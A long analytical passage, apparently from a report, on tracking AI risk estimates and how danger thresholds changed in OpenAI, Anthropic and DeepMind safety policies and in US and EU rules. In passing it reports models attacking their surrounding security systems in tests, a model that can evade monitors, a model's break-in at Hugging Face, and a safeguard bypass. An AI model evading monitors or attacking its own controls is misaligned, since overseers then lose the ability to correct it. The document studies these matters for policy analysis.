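Khan's estimate is higher than Carlsmith's, but she offered it as reassurance. The difference doesn't establish that she was more worried than Carlsmith, or that officials in general had become more worried than researchers.

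Carlsmith's estimate can be compared with others, within limits. He gives a lower bound, so a later estimate of 15% wouldn't prove that he had become more worried. His estimate also covers fewer causes than ESPAI's general question. It leaves out, for example, a war in which people misuse obedient AI. At a constant yearly risk, his 10% over 48 years would become about 20% over a century. If he thinks nearly all the danger comes before 2070, it would stay near 10%. A comparison with ESPAI's hundred-year question therefore has to use the whole range from 10% to 20%, all of which is well above the researchers' median of 5%.

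Carlsmith also explains how his method may have affected the result, and he asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". He splits the argument into premises, estimates the probability of each and multiplies them. People are often reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises lowers the product. Someone who never assigns a premise more than 90% can reach at most 73% with three premises, 53% with six and 35% with ten. Using very few premises can make the estimate too high, because it can hide how many separate things must go wrong. An expert who estimated the risk in one step in 2022 and multiplies six premises in 2026 may therefore give a lower figure only because her method changed.

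A personal estimate is useful for tracking only if it comes with an outcome, a cause, a deadline, any assumptions about safeguards or regulation, and the date the person gave it. It also helps to know whether the number is a considered forecast or a quick answer to an interviewer.

### Changing a question without breaking the record

Survey questions sometimes have to change because a milestone becomes obsolete or a wording turns out to confuse people. *Bridging* keeps results comparable across the change. Before retiring the old wording, the organisers give it to a random half of the respondents and the new wording to the other half, in the same wave. The two halves have the same mix of people and have lived through the same events, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording.

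Suppose 38% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more in one wave. In the next wave, 43% do so under the old wording and 51% under the new wording. Of the apparent 13-point jump from 38% to 51%, five points are a change in opinion and eight are an effect of the wording. Later waves can use only the new question, and analysts can subtract eight points from their results to compare them with the older ones.

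In 2023, Grace and colleagues used two definitions of AI safety research when asking how much society should prioritise it. The old definition came with four examples, and the new one added a fifth, on finding and reducing bias in AI models. Answers to the two versions differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, well within chance, so the team pooled all 1,329 of them.

That was reasonable, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out a difference. If the two groups were about equal in size, the test could have missed a gap of almost five percentage points in the share of researchers who want safety given more priority. The reported share rose only slightly between 2022 and 2023, when it reached 70%, so the new example could account for the whole rise or could have hidden a larger one. The increase from 49% in 2016 is far too big for the new example to explain.

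A bridge works best when each half of the panel sees only one question. A panel member who has just written 5% will probably write "1 in 20" when next asked for odds, to be consistent. Asking her months later would avoid this, but events in between could change her mind. The correction for wording may also become outdated, because experts who have read about Karger's experiment may no longer react to rare-event examples as newcomers do. Organisers would therefore be wise to repeat the bridge every few waves.

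Some corrections work better as ratios than as percentage points. If a new format cuts every estimate to a tenth of its original value, subtracting a fixed number of points will produce negative probabilities for anyone who started low. The median can stay the same even when a change in wording or opinion shifts other answers, so comparing the full distribution of answers to both versions of the question is safer.

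LEAP could fix its scenario question by splitting the panel in the next wave that includes it. Half would predict the vote share as before, and half would give the probability that each scenario will be the closest match. That would preserve the comparison with 2025 and show how far the 23% was from the experts' actual probability. ESPAI could test response format in a similar way, by giving a few hundred researchers Karger's list of rare events before the extinction question. That would show how far, if at all, the 5% estimate falls when respondents see the list first.

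## Thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

Researchers can measure shifts in where a company places the danger line by tracking changes in the wording of its safety policy, whereas survey organisers try to keep their wording fixed so that only opinion can change. When OpenAI or Anthropic rewrites its description of a dangerous ability, it restates where it thinks danger begins, or at least where it is willing to act. Both companies and Google DeepMind have published several versions of their policies since 2023, and anyone can compare them. The policies also come from the companies that train the most capable systems, whose staff are under-represented in ESPAI.

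### Turning versions into data

An analyst can track changes in a table with one row for each kind of risk in each version of the policy, and separate columns for the capability threshold, the required response and the evidence standard.

Coders can classify a change in a threshold by comparing which systems, real or imagined, meet the old and new definitions. They don't need to judge how dangerous any system is. If the new definition covers every system the old one did and more, the line has moved down. If the old definition covers every system the new one does and more, the line has moved up. If each covers systems the other doesn't, the right entry is "unclear".

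Many thresholds join two conditions with "or". A system crosses the line as soon as it meets the easier condition, so if a and b are the capability levels at which it would meet each one, the line is at

c* = min(a, b)

Editing the harder condition then changes nothing in practice.

The response column needs separate entries for training, internal use and public release. For the evidence standard, the analyst records who has to prove what, who decides, and whether an outsider checks. If a company drops a risk from its policy, the analyst leaves a gap in the series. Entering an infinitely high threshold would overstate the change, since the company may handle that risk elsewhere.

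Two people should code the versions separately, ideally without knowing what the company did next. A coder who knows that OpenAI later released a model it had rated Critical will be tempted to read its older rules as stricter than they were.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company applied to its Astra model in 2026, keeps only the high and critical grades.

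Under both versions, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The *exploit condition* is that it can, without human help, find previously unknown security flaws of every severity and build working exploits for them. The *attack condition* is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
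|---|---|---|
| Where the exploit condition must hold | "across all software projects" | "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Attack condition | New strategies against hardened targets | Same |
| Stated danger of exploits for all software | "would lead to catastrophe" | "could lead to catastrophe" |

The 2023 exploit condition, read literally, was almost impossible to meet, because a model that failed to break even one program would fall short. Any model that can break all software can also break many hardened critical systems, but a model could do the second without the first. The 2025 definition therefore covers every model the old one did and some others, so the line it describes is lower.

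How far the threshold moved in practice depends on the attack condition, which OpenAI did not change. If a model would meet that condition before the edited one, the edit made no difference.

It's also unclear whether OpenAI had come to see more danger. It doesn't mention the new wording in any of the twelve items in its 2025 change log, and its stated rationale still refers to exploits for "all software", with "would" softened to "could". Most likely, somebody wanted a threshold that evaluators could test. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi was glad the 2023 policy existed but thought its Critical thresholds were too high. OpenAI later moved toward his view on cyberattacks.

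OpenAI's High and Critical levels are close, differing mostly in a few qualifiers. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The Critical level adds "many" systems, "critical" ones, flaws of "all" severities, and no human help. These qualifiers leave evaluators a lot of discretion, and models were moving through this range quickly. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

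### What a Critical rating requires

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would stop developing models that scored Critical and would release only those that scored Medium or below. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical. From these two facts alone, the company seems to have abandoned its rule.

The governance section of the 2023 policy complicates the comparison. OpenAI planned to score each model both with and without safeguards, and its limits on development and release applied to the score with safeguards.

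| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a model with Critical abilities | Allowed if safeguards bring the score down to High | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Releasing it | Allowed if safeguards bring the score down to medium | Allowed if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| How OpenAI judges the safeguards | Repeats the capability tests on the safeguarded model | Assesses each safeguard, then makes an overall judgement |
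| Who decides | Company leadership, which the board can overrule | Same |

The 2023 policy did not ban the release of a model with Critical abilities. It listed giving access only to trusted parties as a safeguard that might lower the score.

Would Astra have passed the 2023 test? Its cybersecurity score would have had to fall two grades, from Critical to medium, while testers tried their hardest to get round the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

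1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

That would be hard to reconcile with a medium score. But refusals are only one of OpenAI's safeguards. It also runs detectors on the conversation, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and at first gave only a group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Repeated attempts also aren't independent. Nobody can look up whether Astra would have passed the 2023 test, because OpenAI gave up this kind of scoring in 2025 and called it "flawed".

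OpenAI reasonably argued that repeating a capability test on a model trained to refuse mostly measures how the model responds to that test's wording, and misses safeguards such as monitoring and account bans. Still, the old method gave outsiders a definite pass mark, which "sufficiently minimize" does not. The apparent loosening is therefore partly a change in scoring, but the evidence standard does seem to have become looser.

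The 2025 rule on development is stricter as written, since it calls for a halt until a standard exists. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it released Astra under the old text and described the new safeguards in blog posts. *Path to Astra* lists protections against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. A generous reader could treat this as the missing standard, though it doesn't state what test result would have stopped the release.

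### How sure OpenAI had to be

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI tightened security on that basis. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Acting before proof lowers the line in practice, because the response begins at the capability level where tests can no longer rule out that a model meets the threshold, which is lower than the level where they can confirm it.

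The published evidence for the rating includes a perfect score on one public test and expert assessments in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It is debatable whether this amounts to "many" critical systems. OpenAI seems to have either read its threshold cautiously or relied on the attack condition. If it read "many" less cautiously next year, the threshold would rise even if the policy's text stayed the same.

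The evidence about safeguards is mixed. OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but if there were 300 tests, for example, a true rate of about 1% could still produce no attempts.

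Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. Monitoring is one of the safeguards that justified the release. OpenAI has no published formula for weighing better behaviour against lower transparency, so it relied on judgement to make the decision.

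OpenAI's safety policy now leaves outside checks more to the company's discretion. In 2023, the policy said that qualified, independent third parties would audit OpenAI's evaluations, at intervals set by its internal safety advisory group. The 2025 version provides for outside testing if OpenAI deems it warranted and when it is "available and feasible". The 2023 policy also gave the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

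A threshold also works only if somebody notices that a model is near it. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### The rest of the 2025 revision

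Someone who followed only cyberattacks would conclude that OpenAI lowered its danger line in 2025. The other Critical thresholds give a different picture.

| Risk | Critical in 2023 | Critical in 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Exploits for all software, or new attacks from a goal alone | Exploits for many hardened critical systems, or the same attacks | Down |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, helps *anyone* create a known one, or completes the whole production process alone | The "anyone" condition is gone | Up |
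| AI research | Does AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the computing needed | Is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Up |
| Surviving and copying itself | Can do so profitably with minimal instruction, or can escape current security | No threshold, further study | Gap |
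| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Same conditions as for biological and chemical weapons | No threshold, further study | Gap |
| Persuasion | Can get almost anyone to act against their own interests | Dropped | Gap |

Under OpenAI's 2023 policy, a model that did competent AI research by itself and found one twofold saving in computing would have rated Critical. Under the 2025 policy, it would rate Critical only if it was also superhuman or sped up progress fivefold. Similarly, a model that let anyone make a known biological weapon would now rate High instead of Critical, so OpenAI would need safeguards before release but would not have to halt development.

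One threshold fell, two rose and three disappeared. Combining these changes into a single score would be a mistake, because there is no basis for equating a step in biology with a step in hacking. But the cyber threshold is clearly the exception, so quoting it alone would mislead.

OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to undo. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and now handles it through its rules on political use and its investigations of misuse.

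Persuasion later returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no detailed levels for it. The document runs alongside the Preparedness Framework and repeats its 2025 Critical wording for the top cyber tier, but it defines severe harm differently, as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An analyst who combined the two documents into one series would wrongly report that OpenAI had lowered its threshold for severe harm from thousands of deaths to 50.

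### Fixed baselines and rivals' conduct

OpenAI's 2025 policy prevents one kind of unnoticed drift by using a fixed baseline. A model reaches High for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. In 2023, OpenAI compared the lower levels with "existing resources" such as textbooks and search engines, which improve every year.

Suppose a novice's chance of making a weapon is 2% with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models adds four percentage points. If the threshold is a ten-point increase over the tools that exist when each model is released, none of the models reaches it, although the chance climbs to 22%. The third model crosses the threshold if the increase is measured from 2021. OpenAI similarly fixed 2024 as the baseline for its AI research thresholds.

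Another clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a system with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision in a footnote.

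The argument for such a clause is based on *marginal risk*, the danger one company adds to what is already there. Suppose an OpenAI release with weak safeguards would create a 1% yearly risk of disaster if nobody else had such a system. A reckless rival then releases one that creates a 2% risk. Because attackers can already use the rival's system, OpenAI's release would add only 0.1 percentage points. If OpenAI tolerates adding up to 0.5 points, it would have refused to release its system before the rival did but would release it now, and total risk would have gone from zero to 2.1%. OpenAI would still tolerate the same amount of added risk, but the public would face more danger than the company would once have been willing to cause.

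Because OpenAI has to announce any use of this clause, a tracker could at least record the date. The company defended Astra's release by pointing to its safeguards, without invoking a rival. But under the 2025 policy, OpenAI's safety advisory group must also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce this. The test therefore becomes easier to pass as rivals release more capable models.

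### A framework under revision

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* adds that most of the document dates from 2023 and that models are now approaching or reaching thresholds that were only hypothetical when it was written.

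No replacement seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which would be a different kind of danger line.

The new version's labels will need careful reading, because OpenAI could raise the level at which development stops without changing the definition of Critical. It could do this by adding a grade above Critical and moving the halt there.

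### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic built its policy on if-then commitments. If a model gained a certain ability, the company had to bring in a stricter package of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic detailed ASL-2 and ASL-3 from the start but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more. The table draws on Anthropic's (2026) version log and its announcement of version 3.0.

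| Version | Capability threshold | Required response | Evidence standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Detailed up to ASL-3 | Safeguards as a condition of training and launching models | Tests every three months, with a margin for further scaling |
| 2.0, October 2024 | – | – | Tests every six months |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds help for moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and splits AI research into two levels | – | Review of thresholds whenever safeguards step up |
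| 2.2, May 2025 | – | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI research threshold set at two years of past progress in one | Company plans separated from recommendations to the industry | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold | Makes clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | – |
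| 3.2, April 2026 | – | – | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, can request outside review and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | – | Changes how Anthropic updates its risk assessments between reports |

The smaller edits show why thresholds and required responses need to stay in separate columns. Version 2.2 changed no threshold, but it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a foreign state, from the people ASL-3 security has to defend against. Previously, only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders were excluded. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it narrowed the required response in the same month the company first put ASL-3 into effect.

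Version 3.1 is harder to code because it clarified an ambiguous threshold. In version 3.0, the threshold for AI research was AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities. The two can differ widely. If the pace grows only with the square root of researchers' productivity, because computing power is also a bottleneck, then doubling productivity speeds up progress by a factor of 1.4, and doubling the pace takes a fourfold gain in productivity. The line rose for readers who had assumed the productivity meaning, but Anthropic considers the substance unchanged, so the fair entry is "ambiguity resolved upwards".

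### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote its safety policy in version 3.0 partly because of a "zone of ambiguity". It had expected it to be clear when a model crossed a threshold, but models came close and the tests could not show whether they had crossed. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high.

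A hypothetical example shows how a test can become this uninformative. Evaluators start by assuming a 50% chance that a model could really help someone make a biological weapon. Of the models that could, 98% pass the quick tests, but so do 80% of those that couldn't. A fail is therefore good evidence that the model couldn't help, because it lowers the probability to 9%, but a pass raises it only to 55%, which is almost no evidence of danger.

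Slower studies are more convincing, but Anthropic found that more powerful models were already available by the time a long laboratory trial had finished. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that some evaluations can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a model that passes them hasn't necessarily crossed it.

The evidence standard matters more when there is a wider range in which tests can neither rule out danger nor prove it. Suppose tests can rule out danger up to level 3 on some scale and can prove it only from level 5. A company that acts whenever it can't rule out danger effectively sets its line at level 3, while one that waits for proof sets it at level 5, even if their policies word the threshold identically. Anthropic says it took the cautious approach and applied the safeguards, but it complained that uncertainty is a weak argument for asking competitors and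 governments to act too.

### What version 3.0 separated

Anthropic gave two further reasons for the rewrite. The first was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on AI safety had made little progress. The second was that one company might not be able to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judges that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

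Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy instead contains two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The other matches capabilities to the safeguards that Anthropic believes would adequately manage the risk if the whole industry adopted them. A separate roadmap sets public goals for safety work, and Anthropic describes these goals as nonbinding.

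Anthropic now has two lists that can be tracked over time. The industry list is closer to a danger line in the sense used here, since it sets out what Anthropic thinks would make each capability level acceptable. The company list covers what Anthropic itself will do. The industry list could stay fixed for years while the company's own practice fell further behind it, and an analyst who coded only the industry list would miss this drift.

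On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out confidently that its models had crossed one of its AI research thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect two weeks later. An obvious objection is that Anthropic weakened a commitment just as it was about to constrain the company. The timing alone proves little, because a company also learns that it wrote a threshold badly when its models approach it.

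Anthropic's stated reasons were that a single company can't carry out the response alone and that the evidence is too unclear to persuade others. It did not claim that its risk curve had fallen. Its argument resembles the reasoning that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise, in which competition is used to justify weaker limits.

Anthropic can argue that a rule it could not keep would have protected nobody, and that stopping alone would leave AI development to less careful companies. Whether that is right depends on how much its restraint influences others. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies soon after it published the first version of its own, which suggests that its example has some influence. This is a reason for Anthropic to be cautious about loosening its policy.

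Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the company's risk reports to address the gaps between its current safeguards and its recommendations to the industry. Researchers could code these gaps in each report to track whether the safeguards are catching up with the recommendations, which no earlier version made possible.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, are similar in scope to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In the February 2025 version, DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. Anthropic's two lists came a year later, but they include some measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other developers do.

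In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety policy, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. The two companies had similar technology but disagreed about whether such a policy should cover this risk. An average of thresholds across companies would hide this disagreement, and could shift merely because one company added or removed a category.

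### What the companies did

A policy records a stated line. Two episodes in 2026 allow a comparison with conduct.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's actions |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | Pauses some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Can't rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Still has its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold |
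| 28 August | Restarts that run |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases Astra |

The two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. Accepting the delay and the ongoing extra computing while racing competitors suggests that OpenAI takes its safety policy seriously.

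This was not quite the halt described in the 2025 policy, because smaller training runs and evaluations continued under stricter controls. Accounts also differ in how they describe the obligation. The policy uses the word "halt", Forlini writes of a commitment to pause, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring the company to slow down. A coder should use the policy text for the obligation and record the conduct as a partial halt.

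It is also unclear what caused the two-week pause. It followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, but OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. The threshold was reached within weeks of the incident, so no one can say how long OpenAI would have paused for the threshold alone. A Critical rating with no such incident around the same time would be a clearer test.

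Anthropic's withholding of Mythos, described earlier, lasted about four months, compared with 27 days from OpenAI's first public warning about Astra to its release. Anthropic's written policy doesn't seem to explain the decision. The company limited Mythos to partners working on cyber defence, but the thresholds in the policy's version log cover only weapons of mass destruction and AI research, not cyberattacks. Anthropic issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 while it held the model back, and no change in the log deals with hacking. The closest entry is a statement in version 3.1 that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it.

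Anthropic appears to have acted more cautiously on cyberattacks than its published thresholds required, and a coder who relied on the policy would have missed the longer of the two delays. To show how much risk it tolerates, the company would have to publish its estimates of the risk from releasing Mythos in February and in June. The difference would show how much risk it thought the safeguards had removed, and the June estimate would be a level of risk it had accepted.

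## Thresholds in laws, official strategies and officials' statements

Governments publish less than OpenAI or Anthropic do about where they think the danger begins. A law needs a trigger that a court can apply, so legislators tend to use something countable, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, rather than the ability they fear. Officials also have reasons to stay vague, because a rival can learn from a published line how far it can go, and the government is embarrassed if a domestic company crosses the line and nothing happens. Many people draft an official text, and they may agree on a sentence only because it doesn't specify where the line is.

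Official documents show what a government requires and of whom, and which dangers it lists. An analyst can code them in the same three columns as a company's policy (capability threshold, required response and evidence standard), plus a column for who was in office and one for emphasis. The emphasis column is useful because many official texts change only in which risks they mention and how prominently.

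Whether a legal threshold is a danger line depends on what the law requires of a company that crosses it. If the company has to stop, the government is treating systems above the threshold as unacceptable, but if it only has to file a report, the threshold marks the point at which officials want to start examining systems.

### American documents since 2023

| Document | Trigger | Response | Who judges |
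|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ training operations, standing in for dangerous abilities | Reports to the government | The company counts, and the Commerce Department can redefine the trigger |
| Repeal, January 2025 | Gap | None | – |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Secret tests of hacking ability | Voluntary early access for up to 30 days | Director of the National Security Agency |
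| Export-control directive, 12 June 2026 | Unpublished | Licence for any foreign access to two models | Commerce Department |
| Accord with six companies, September 2026 | "Frontier models", with no threshold | Voluntary internal controls | Company teams, outside auditors and a board committee |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA (Federal Register, 2023). Owners of data centres able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. Such a centre would need about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical top speed, and about a month at 40% of that speed.

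The number was a proxy for a written definition. Biden's officials wanted to know about any "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Their examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so the threshold applied to what the model could do without them. The Secretary of Commerce was to replace the numbers with better technical conditions and keep those conditions up to date.

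Companies above the 10²⁶ threshold had to describe their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself. They could continue training while they reported. The threshold was the level at which scrutiny began, so it would be a mistake to plot it as the level of AI that the Biden administration found unacceptable.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed another, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The threshold is best recorded as a gap after the repeal, as it is when a company drops a risk from its policy. Trump cancelled the order in a batch with others on his first day, so the repeal is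 weak evidence that anyone in the new administration had considered the 10²⁶ figure and found it too low.

*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and the order's section on this access cannot be used to create compulsory licensing. Because the tests are secret, the agency could make them harder to pass without outsiders knowing that the threshold had changed.

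Coders should work from the text of the order, not from news accounts of it. Fortune (2026) described a review of up to a month before public release, but the order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners. The two releases can be months apart, as they were for Anthropic's Mythos.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the signed order, which gives the government 30 days, with a rejected draft from May that gave it up to 90. Some industry officials had pushed for 14. Less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. Nobody learned much about the danger of AI in that time, so the cut from 90 days to 30 is an unusually clear case of a change made almost purely to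 the required response, for competitive reasons.

Even so, the order was a departure for an administration that had resisted AI rules. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the arrival of new AI models prompted it. If so, officials' danger line may not have moved. They could have believed since 2025 that AI able to break into well-defended systems needs vetting, but had no such AI to vet. The text of a new rule doesn't show whether officials lowered their danger line or AI became capable enough to reach it.

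### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming compulsory licensing, his Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring the company to get permission before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including giving access to foreigners on its own staff. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records that the department ended the directive on 30 June.

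This is the strictest response in the table, and its trigger is the hardest to state. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig relays Anthropic's account that officials were concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable's help with tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It also argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports.

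Anthropic had an interest in describing the standard as absurd. But if a single way around the safeguards was enough to cross the line, nearly every frontier model on sale crossed it, and the government enforced it against only one company. If officials knew something worse about Fable, outsiders can't tell where the line was.

Biden's definition ignored safeguards, whereas the directive, by Anthropic's account, depended on their failure. A model could therefore count as dangerous under one and acceptable under the other even if the two administrations held the same views about AI. The directive ended after 18 days, so the outcome probably depended on something other than the models' raw ability. Anthropic may have repaired the safeguards, officials may have reconsidered the evidence, or the company may have persuaded them.

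The directive also restricted access by nationality, so an American in Ohio could use a model that a Canadian colleague at the next desk could not. That restriction makes sense if the worry is foreign spies or hackers, but not if the worry is that the model itself might escape human control, because it could do that while an American was using it. The episode is therefore evidence about officials' tolerance for misuse by foreigners, but offers very little evidence about where they put the danger of losing control.

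The emphasis had changed by September 29, when Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Under the accord, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and a committee of independent directors oversees this work.

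In July the Congressional Research Service had described American policy as moving away from safety, in the sense of alignment, and towards security against attack. The accord, made under the same president, includes alignment again. Mascellino connects the clause on hacking to a series of incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, so officials may well have learned from these incidents over the summer. But the companies also signed the accord, so it may reflect their views as much as the government's.

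On paper, the accord changed the emphasis and the evidence standard, and its main addition was outside auditors. It creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Europe's number and its definition

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

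The threshold for systemic risk stayed at 10²⁵ when the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines contain a lower figure, 10²³, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. An analyst could mistake this for a hundredfold cut in the systemic-risk threshold.

Europe's 10²⁵ threshold carries heavier duties than Biden's 10²⁶ threshold did, but neither requires a developer to stop there. The tenfold difference therefore doesn't show that Europe sees danger at a lower level of computing. The same amount of training computation also produces more capable systems each year, so the systems at a fixed threshold gradually change.

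The Act also defines "high-impact capabilities" in words, as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Read literally, this line rises every time somebody builds a better model, so a system that was among the best in 2024 could fall outside the definition by 2027 with its abilities unchanged. The computing threshold, by contrast, stays fixed and covers more and more models. A coder has to track both and note which one decides a given case. The threshold creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, and the definition matters when a developer disputes that presumption or when the Commission wants to designate a model that used less computing.

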